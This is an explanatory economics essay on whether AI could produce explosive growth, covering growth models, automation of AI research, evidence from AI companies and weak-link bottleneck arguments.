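Regulation is in the "unlikely" group. Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems or require people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the profits and military advantages would be so large that countries would find it hard to hold back together for decades. They compare AI with the textile machinery that Britain tried to keep to itself from the 1780s to the 1840s, when smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad despite the bans. The example supports their claim that people evade such bans, but this important technology still took decades to spread, and a similar delay with AI could be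 enough to keep annual growth below 30 per cent.

Building factories, power stations and data centres also takes time. China's economy has grown by about 10 per cent a year for long periods and by about 15 per cent in its best years, and Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help builders to double that. They calculate that delays of a few years between investment and its results would reduce growth only slightly. If the world could expand its capital stock by 30 per cent a year, they write, slow building would not prevent explosive growth. But whether the world could expand it that fast is close to the question in dispute. China could also copy methods and import machines from richer countries, which the world as a whole could not do.

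Energy and land leave room for much more growth. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that these limits allow output to grow at least a hundredfold even if nobody learns to use resources more efficiently. At 30 per cent a year, output would grow a hundredfold in about 18 years.

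A fixed input changes the long-run result. Land and other natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income. If their share stayed at 5 per cent and machines did all the work, long-run output growth would be 1/0.05, or 20, times TFP growth. TFP growth of 1 per cent a year would then raise output by 20 per cent a year, compared with about 1.5 per cent when capital's share is a third. With a resource share of 10 per cent, output would grow by 10 per cent a year. Without TFP growth, the expansion would eventually stop, but it would slow gradually. With a 5 per cent share, a thousandfold increase in machines would lower a from 1.5 to about 1.06, which still gives growth of 16 per cent a year.

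Resources would limit growth sooner if their share of income rose as they became scarce. Trammell and Korinek think this share has stayed low only because people keep finding ways to use resources more efficiently. If the economy grew faster than those improvements, growth would slow even with every job automated.

People may also prefer human teachers, therapists or priests, however good the machines are. Erdil and Besiroglu call this "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. In their most pessimistic case, people have to do a quarter of tasks, and other products are poor substitutes for those tasks. Output still rises about eightfold once machines do the rest. Growth would average 30 per cent a year if that rise took about eight years, but only 11 per cent if it took twenty. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising.

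Physical laws set much more distant limits. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computers on Earth could in principle support 10^17 virtual workers, millions of times the current population, although energy would limit the number sooner. These limits would allow explosive growth to start but would end it within decades.

The remaining objections include that the hardest tasks may be slow to automate and that firms cannot trust AI systems to work unsupervised. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, it would grow by about 12 per cent a year, which is well short of explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu think the increase would take 40 years at most, which implies annual growth of at least about 26 per cent.

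Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work. If the nine objections were independent, with chances near the middle of each range, the probability would be only about 27 per cent. They put it higher because the objections are related. If AI is good enough at solving problems to overcome one obstacle, it can probably overcome others. They argue that a probability below 20 per cent is unreasonably low, but that high confidence is unwarranted because the models go far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. Davidson's estimate, which they report as 30 per cent given sufficiently advanced AI, is close to the result for independent objections.

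### When machines might do most work

These probabilities assume that AI capable of nearly all work arrives at some point this century. Hinton's range, given in 2023, was 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. In 2025, Trammell and Korinek reported a median forecast of 2033 for AGI on the prediction website Metaculus, though that definition covers intellectual tasks but not physical ones. They also noted that the amount of data AI needs to learn a skill had roughly halved each year. They estimated that, at that pace, AI could within one to two decades learn from as few examples as people do.

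If full automation takes until the late 2030s or the 2040s, it will come after the period that most ten-year forecasts cover. The CBO's forecast could then be roughly correct about growth to 2036 and still give little guidance about the 2040s. Partial automation could raise growth sooner, but growth of 30 per cent a year by the mid-2030s would require either full automation much earlier or another source of acceleration.

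## What follows if AI automates research

Growth could also accelerate if AI took over research before most other work. Only a small share of the workforce does research, much of it on computers, so firms would need far fewer machines to automate it than to automate driving, nursing and construction. The effect on growth depends on the idea production function, g = θ · R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort and A is the level of technology.

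### Machines in place of researchers

As long as people do the research, R grows only when laboratories hire. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system gets out of each unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available for research, which the industry calls compute. AI labour is then compute times efficiency, so R = C · A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this step to models that computer scientists wrote from 1985 onwards. Putting it into the idea production function gives

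g = θ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Better software makes the next improvement harder to find, as before, but now it also lets the same computers do the work of more researchers. With compute fixed, the growth rate rises with the level of technology if λ is greater than β. This is the hyperbolic equation with B = λ − β.

If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15 per cent, so doublings come faster and faster. If β is 1.25 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 16 per cent and progress slows. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would lower the growth rate by 43 per cent in the first case and 58 per cent in the second.

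Automation would speed up progress even with β above λ, provided that compute kept growing. If compute grows by n per cent a year, AI labour grows by n + g. Growth is steady when λ(n + g) equals βg, which gives

g = λn / (β − λ)

With λ at 1, β at 1.5 and compute growing by 30 per cent a year, software efficiency improves by 60 per cent a year. A human workforce growing by 30 per cent a year would improve it by only 20 per cent a year.

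Ord argues that accelerating progress need not lead to a singularity. In the equation above, each doubling of technology multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. If each doubling instead added the same amount to the growth rate, progress would still be faster than any exponential but would never reach infinity in a finite time. Ord also points out that each improvement requires a full cycle in which one AI system builds the next. If that cycle always took at least a month, there could be at most 12 rounds of improvement a year, so progress could not become infinite in a finite time. Both points concern whether progress becomes infinite, and growth would reach 30 per cent a year long before that.

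### A network of research fields

How much work AI can do depends only partly on how efficient its software is. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine software research with hardware research, which increases the computing power that a dollar buys, and general research, which raises TFP in the rest of the economy.

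Their model has two kinds of feedback. The technological feedback runs between research fields, because better software or better chips supply more AI labour to all of them. The economic feedback runs through output, because a richer economy can pay for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive, in their sense of accelerating without end, if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

The symbols have these meanings:

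- fY is the share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services.
- fS, fH and fA are the shares of tasks that AI does in software, hardware and general research.
- βS, βH and βA measure how quickly research gets harder in those three fields.
- α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share.

The condition comes from tracing a 1 per cent increase in AI labour through the feedback loop, with the number of people fixed and λ equal to 1. Research effort on software rises by fS per cent, which eventually makes software fS/βS per cent more efficient. Chips improve by fH/βH per cent in the same way. TFP rises by fA/βA per cent, and output rises by more than that because higher TFP leads to further investment. AI's direct contribution to production raises output by another fY per cent once capital has caught up. AI labour then increases again, because software and chips are better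 and higher output pays for more chips. If this second increase is more than 1 per cent, each round is larger than the last.

Davidson and colleagues set β at 1 for software (βS), 0.2 for hardware (βH) and 3.1 for general research (βA). The hardware figure matches Bloom and colleagues' estimate for computer chips, and the general research figure matches their estimate for the whole US economy. With a labour share of about 0.6, fully automating goods production would add 1 to the sum, software research 1, hardware research 5 and general research 0.54.

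| What AI automates | Sum of the four terms |
|---|---|
| 13.3% of tasks in all four sectors | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.00 |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 |
| All general research, nothing else | 0.54 |
| All software research and 5% of each other sector | 1.33 |
| 67% of software research and 5% of each other sector | 1.00 |

Growth accelerates when the sum exceeds 1. AI would have to do only about 13 per cent of the work in every sector to reach that point, mainly because hardware contributes two-thirds of the sum when automation is equal everywhere. If chips became harder to improve as quickly as software does (βH = 1), the required share would rise to 28 per cent. Automating general research alone would not accelerate growth, even if AI did all of it.

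Davidson and colleagues also simulated the case in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in every other sector. They set the starting speeds from recent trends in AI progress and found a singularity within six years. The six years begin once software research is fully automated, so the result does not give a calendar date. The simulation also does not allow for a deliberate slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive urged on the industry in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

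Six years is far shorter than the 61 years in the earlier example of world output, mainly because AI software improves much faster than the economy grows. With a B of only 0.2, the formula 1/(B · g) implies that a quantity growing at a continuous rate of 92 per cent a year reaches infinity in about 5 years, while world output, growing at 3 per cent, takes 167 years.

An explosion in software would take longer to show up in GDP. If AI does 5 per cent of the work in producing goods and services, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises output by only 0.05 per cent, even after capital has caught up. For this alone to produce growth of 30 per cent a year, AI labour would have to increase about 190-fold every year. Adding the benefits of faster general research lowers the figure to about 30-fold, but only once the discoveries have reached production. In the model, AI labour can grow this fast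 near a singularity, where it increases without limit. In a real economy, some obstacle might stop the process before output had accelerated nearly as much, unless AI had by then taken over a larger share of ordinary work.

### How quickly software and chips get harder to improve

Studies of software usually report r, the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. It equals λ/β, so progress accelerates with fixed compute if r is above 1. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems.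 Davidson and colleagues' βS of 1 corresponds to an r of 1, which is a reasonable middle value. But because 1 is also the threshold, a small error in either direction changes whether software research alone is enough to accelerate progress.

The estimates for modern AI are no more precise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.86 as the continuous growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies, so staff numbers multiply by about 2.4 each year. The table divides several measures of efficiency growth by that rate.

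| What became more efficient | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, counting only innovations that help equally at every size, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Training for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| First-stage training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training to a fixed level of general capability, Epoch AI | 6-fold | 2.1 |
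| Training to match a level that others have already reached, MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 3.2–4.8 |

The first four measures come from studies that Tadepalli combined into a baseline r of 1.07. The fifth comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and the last from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The last column is only a rough guide because some of the studies cover years before 2022, when staff numbers probably grew more slowly. The studies also measure different things. The fourth row is the most relevant because an automated laboratory needs AI that is cheap to run, but it rests on a small set of models over a short period. MIRI's figure is less relevant because a developer who is catching up can copy much of what others have learned.

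For chips, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start with an r of about 5, equivalent to a β of 0.2. They lower it to 3, assuming that people's thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to hardware research and that equipment and materials make up the rest. They then raise it to about 6 because better chips also make it possible to train better models, and finally lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They accept that chips may be approaching physical limits but still expect r to stay well above 1.

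They put the chance that feedback would accelerate progress at about 50 per cent for software alone, 65 per cent for chip technology alone and 75 per cent for the two combined. If AI and robots also built the chip factories, the chance would rise to 90 per cent. These are judgements in a rough research note, and they apply only once AI has taken over all the work, and only if nobody intervenes. The estimate for chips has better historical support than the one for software, but feedback through chips is slower because a better design adds no AI labour until a factory has made the chips.

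### Whether research needs more computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so they need computers as well as people. Past estimates of r are calculated as if all gains came from growth in staff, although compute for experiments was growing at the same time. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while compute stayed fixed, each researcher would have less of it.

If doubling both researchers and experiments doubles research effort, and researchers account for 60 per cent of the gain, then holding compute fixed would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.72, too low for progress to accelerate. An r of 1.9, which one of Tadepalli's sources found for language models, would fall to 1.1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite a range of 0.5 to 2 for r after allowing for limited experiments, so they regard the constraint as serious but not decisive.

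Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute, so software alone cannot produce a singularity. Compute and the length of the tasks that AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and the model implies that task length grows in proportion to compute. The data fit this model, but they would also fit one in which compute mattered much less, because nobody has observed several years of rapid progress with compute held constant. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how well research labour can replace compute range from hardly at all to easily.

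Limited compute is a weaker constraint in Davidson and colleagues' full network than in software alone, because better chips and higher output both supply more compute. It therefore affects how fast an acceleration happens more than whether one is possible. A company can copy a better program in hours, but new factories and power stations take years to build.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The standard equation also treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading scientists. In Tadepalli's model, AI becomes more efficient, so the same computers do more work on tasks that AI can already perform, and more capable, so it can perform a larger share of research tasks.

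If compute and human staff stay fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes both more efficient and more capable fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that only people can do hold back the whole project. As AI becomes capable of more tasks, the same computers have to cover them all, so efficiency has to improve too. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

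The return on efficiency is the 1.07 given above. To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The measure is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that an AI system completes half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given the mix of short and long tasks in METR's collection, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more compute. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

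Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations from the plausible range of each input. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the input estimates are weak and the model leaves out compute for experiments. More usefully, efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of cases. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. A company's records of how much cheaper its models have become to run would therefore be more informative than another test of what they can do.

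In Tadepalli's model, progress can also accelerate without full automation, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues' condition with fixed shares requires AI to do all software research if it does nothing else. But they likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

### Evidence from AI companies

The most direct evidence that AI speeds up research comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On an index of test scores that included unreleased models, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before.

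The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR was confident training compute had not started growing faster. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the extra speed to AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

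Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details would help other developers go faster. METR also warned that the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

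Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

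Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up one worker would overstate its effect on a company. *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI development at Anthropic, separates engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, from research, such as deciding what to try. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineers are only some of the people involved, experiments need compute, and better algorithms are only part of what improves AI.

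A doubling of speed also does not show that progress feeds on itself. A one-time boost to research raises growth only temporarily, whereas in a self-sustaining process the speedup would keep increasing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures of capability by April 2026 but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. One invention of that kind could raise the pace for a while without any feedback. METR saw nothing that would prevent faster progress over the following 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

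Anthropic has published a rough counterpart to fS. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the company's model Claude has led 26 per cent of its AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90 per cent. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reports that Claude worked with full autonomy on none of the tasks examined. Even if all 26 per cent counted as automated, and AI did 5 per cent of the work in every other sector, the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition would be 0.59. With everything else unchanged, the automated share of software research would have to rise to 67 per cent to meet the condition.

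Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in December 2026 that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can make AI much more capable even if the first stage of training does not improve. He said Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. Three versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Most of the gain came from later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi found a similar pattern in OpenAI's models between 2023 and late 2025. Later training and experiments also need computing power, so these figures do not show that AI can improve without more of it.

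### Mathematics, software and research that needs a laboratory

Of all research fields, AI has gone furthest in mathematics. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems, using an average of about as much computing per problem as its public models use in three hours of reasoning (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). The results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

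These results show that AI can do original research at a level few people reach, but they are weaker evidence of how fast research gets harder. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and its agents solved roughly 9 per cent, presumably the ones that suited them best. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that AI is using up a stock of good open problems that nobody can quickly replace. In the idea production function, a sudden increase in R is raising A quickly, and if β is high, later discoveries would require much more research effort. The answers may also lead mathematicians to new problems, but 28 winners of the Fields Medal have warned that the present approach could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding.

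AI can do research in mathematics and software without equipment, and a computer can often check the result within minutes, which also gives AI a clear signal to learn from. Most research lacks these advantages. A chemist has to make the compound, and a medical researcher has to wait to see whether patients recover. Even a result about computing may have no immediate use. One of OpenAI's proofs reduced the theoretical number of steps needed to multiply very large matrices, an operation that takes up most of the computing in AI, but nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice, according to thezvi.

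Success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will speed up medicine or engineering. General research has a small weight in Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth, so delays in those fields would matter less than delays in chip research, which has by far the largest weight. Chip research combines design work that AI can do on a computer with work on materials, machines and factories that it cannot yet do alone.

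If people continued to do all research that needs a laboratory or factory, growth would accelerate if fY + fS/βS > 1. If AI did all software research and βS were 1, automating any of the work of producing goods and services would be enough. If βS were 1.25, close to the estimate for computer chess, AI would have to do more than 20 per cent of that work.

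## Whether the hardest tasks hold back the whole economy

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than in laboratories, factories and care homes. If cheap software could make up for a shortage of nurses and electricians, growth could accelerate sharply long before machines did every job. Otherwise, the tasks that machines do badly would limit growth across the whole economy. Charles Jones accepts that machines may one day do everything people can, and that growth may then accelerate. But he argues that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks.

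### When every task is essential

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the others, firms use about σ per cent more of it relative to the others. The standard equation combines the amounts of each task, Y1, Y2 and so on, into total output Y:

Y = (Y1^((σ−1)/σ) + Y2^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

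If there are two tasks and σ is 0.5, the equation simplifies to Y = 1/(1/Y1 + 1/Y2). With 2 units of each task, output is 1. Doubling the first task raises output to 1.33, and a millionfold increase raises it to almost 2. Output can never exceed 2, the amount of the second task. The same limit applies for any σ below 1, so every task is essential. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough for unlimited output.

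Economists call essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links." Kremer's 1993 theory of such tasks is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Individual jobs have weak links too. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the work they do besides reading scans.

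Computers provide some evidence that σ is below 1. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculated how much of US private business income goes to computers and related equipment. The share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the collapse in its price should have raised the share.

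Studies of capital and labour also point to a low value. One review of many estimates puts the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3 on average, while two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as an upper limit for σ because, when wages rise, firms also buy machines for tasks that people used to do, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and a later version of their paper uses 0.2, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. All this evidence comes from machines built for particular purposes, so it is little help in predicting how soon a machine that can learn new jobs would be able to do the remaining tasks.

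### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described a result of uneven progress that economists now call Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's because they could take other jobs instead. Live music has therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. People keep buying such services, which therefore take up a growing share of spending.

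Suppose people spend half their money on goods and half on services. Productivity grows by 5 per cent a year in goods and 0.5 per cent in services, so average growth is 2.75 per cent. After about 51 years, the price of goods relative to services falls to a tenth of its starting level. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3, people buy only twice as many goods relative to services as before, so the share of spending on goods falls from 50 to 17 per cent. Average growth is then 1.25 per cent and continues to fall towards 0.5 per cent.

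Rapid progress in one part of the economy thus shrinks that part's share of the economy. Automation has the opposite effect because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and Liu showed in 2024 that the two effects can balance. Better machines reduce capital's share of income, new automation raises it, and growth stays steady even though people still do much of the work.

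In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to AI. They found that bottlenecks could limit growth no matter how good machines became at other tasks, but that growth could explode if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

### Making a group of tasks free

Jones and Tonetti derived a formula for the most extreme kind of partial automation, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Let s be the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. In the equation for output, each task's share of GDP equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. When the supply of a task becomes infinite and σ is below 1, its term falls to zero, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size. Output therefore rises by the factor

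new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to three groups of tasks. Jones and Tonetti count half of all labour income, or a third of GDP, as pay for cognitive work.

| Tasks that become free | Share of GDP | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
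| Everything except the last 5% | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Infinite software would make the economy about 2 per cent larger if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would add 19 per cent, though Jones and Tonetti give the figure as 18. Conversable Economist reports another of Jones's calculations, in which cognitive work accounts for half of all inputs and GDP still rises by only 19 per cent. The formula gives the same result when σ is 0.2.

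These are one-time gains in the level of output, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A 19 per cent gain spread over ten years would add 1.75 percentage points a year, almost doubling US growth. If it took thirty years, as the phrase "a few decades" in Conversable Economist suggests, it would add 0.6 points a year.

The formula also holds the output of all other tasks constant, which leaves displaced workers idle, though in practice many would find other work. If everything AI freed were equally useful in the remaining tasks, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), and free cognitive work would add 78 per cent with σ at 0.3. Spread over ten years, that is 6 points a year. The actual gain would probably take longer, because not all programmers would make good electricians, and the new electricians would need tools and vans. But assuming that workers move rather than stay idle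 raises the gain from 19 to 78 per cent, a difference as large as that from much of the uncertainty about σ. Epoch AI's model, which produces rapid growth with only 30 per cent of tasks automated, lets workers move and uses settings equivalent to a σ of about 0.6.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also used weak links to explain growth since 1950. In their account, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch itself saves almost nothing at that moment. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives

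TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people's own improvement at each task and all other sources of productivity, such as better products. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at −0.1 per cent a year, capital's share at 35 per cent and the machines' lead at 3.6 percentage points. Multiplying the share by the lead and adding the baseline gives about 1.2 per cent a year, which matches actual TFP growth. Over those years the share of tasks done by machines rose from about a third to about 81 per cent.

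They then asked what would have happened if firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950. Even if the machines had improved as fast as they did, 87 per cent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Capital's share of income, which was 42 per cent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero, because under Baumol's cost disease a fast-improving sector's share of income falls. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed half or more of later TFP growth in car making, retail and software, and a fifth in computer manufacturing.

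The weakest part of this work is its measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in each sector, such as assembling engines, and estimate how automated each one was at ten-year intervals. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the baseline would rise to 1.1 per cent. Almost all TFP growth would then have come from something other than automation.

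The lost share of growth also depends on σ, and is at least 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and 134 per cent if it is 0.5. A figure above 100 per cent means TFP would have fallen without new automation. The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly even without new uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge may not be true.

One finding depends much less on ChatGPT. When Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth between capital and labour, labour's part grew by 2.3 per cent a year while capital's part shrank by 1.0 per cent. Machines plainly did not get worse, so the decline makes more sense if firms spread their machines over more and more tasks, leaving less capital for each. This supports the claim that automation was important, but not the figure of 87 per cent.

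### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which part of output funds research. New ideas make machines better at every task, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. The model assumes that ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, with a β of 3. In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. The figures are from the March 2026 version.

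| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy improves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | about 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the present trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The numbers have changed from draft to draft. In Jones's newest slides, from May 2026, growth in the first simulation rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point. In the second, growth rises much more, reaching 13 per cent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor.

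Each simulation has three versions that differ in what happens to the last few tasks. In one, machines eventually do everything. In another, people always do 3 per cent of tasks. In the third, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If AI continues past patterns, the three versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation. If people always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

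They regard the two simulations as extremes and think the real path will probably mix them. The faster one starts with unrealistic growth of more than 4 per cent, about twice what the United States has had, so it describes an economy in which machines outside computing had already begun to improve much faster than they have. It is also not a firm upper limit, because nothing in the model prevents AI from improving machines faster than the computer industry did.

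The slow simulation is closer to an explosion than its growth figures suggest. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ. A 1 per cent rise in output pays for ideas that eventually raise output by a further Φ per cent, so growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Their approximation is

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1−σ)) / 3

where x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5 is people's own improvement and the 3 is total output growth at the start, both in per cent a year. With x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, Φ is close to 1. The full set of parameters gives 0.95, which implies that growth will eventually reach 19 per cent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there.

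Modest changes to the inputs lead to quite different long-run outcomes. Raising σ to 0.5 makes Φ about 1.3, so growth explodes even if automation only continues at its past pace. Halving x to 0.85 reduces Φ to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 per cent a year. Since x comes from ChatGPT's answers and σ from a wide range of estimates, the model is more useful for showing how bottlenecks slow an acceleration than for predicting when one will happen.

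### Bottlenecks within research

Research also consists of many tasks, so it may have weak links too. Charles Jones and Tonetti report that Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development. His analysis, like theirs, depends on the automated tasks' share of total cost. Charles Jones notes that in his own kind of work, a computer can invert a matrix, a standard step in statistics, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

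The formula for free tasks shows how strong this limit could be. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all research work, measured by cost, and σ were 0.3, research output would rise by 35 per cent. At 90 per cent of the work, it would rise 2.7-fold. If σ were 0.5, the increases would be twofold and tenfold. Each of these one-time increases in research effort would speed up progress only for a while. This result is much less favourable to an explosion than the condition that simply adds up each field's automated share.

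Anthropic's figures show Claude leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. As a rough comparison, if that work cost nothing and σ were 0.3, the formula would give a gain of 14 per cent, far below METR's estimate that AI made progress 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. Both figures could be right, because Claude also helps with most of the other work and frees staff to do more of it. METR's estimate may also be too high. But if it is roughly right, a formula that holds all other work constant is a poor guide to how much AI helps a laboratory that can reorganise around it.

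### How fast machines would have to take over the last tasks

Both sides of this dispute expect growth to accelerate as machines take over more work, and both accept that it can explode once no essential task needs a person. They differ on how soon that will be. The model of Jones and Tonetti makes it possible to put the difference in numbers. As long as labour's share of income is steady,

growth of output per person ≈ baseline + x/(1−σ)

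The second term arises because people concentrate on fewer tasks as machines do the rest. With the values for US business since 1950, a baseline of −0.1 per cent, an x of 1.7 per cent and a σ of 0.3, growth is 2.3 per cent a year and the share of tasks that people do halves every 41 years. Sustained growth of 30 per cent a year requires an x of about 21 per cent, which means the share would have to halve every 3.3 years. Changing σ has a smaller effect. The required x is 27 per cent if σ is 0.1 and 15 per cent if σ is 0.5.

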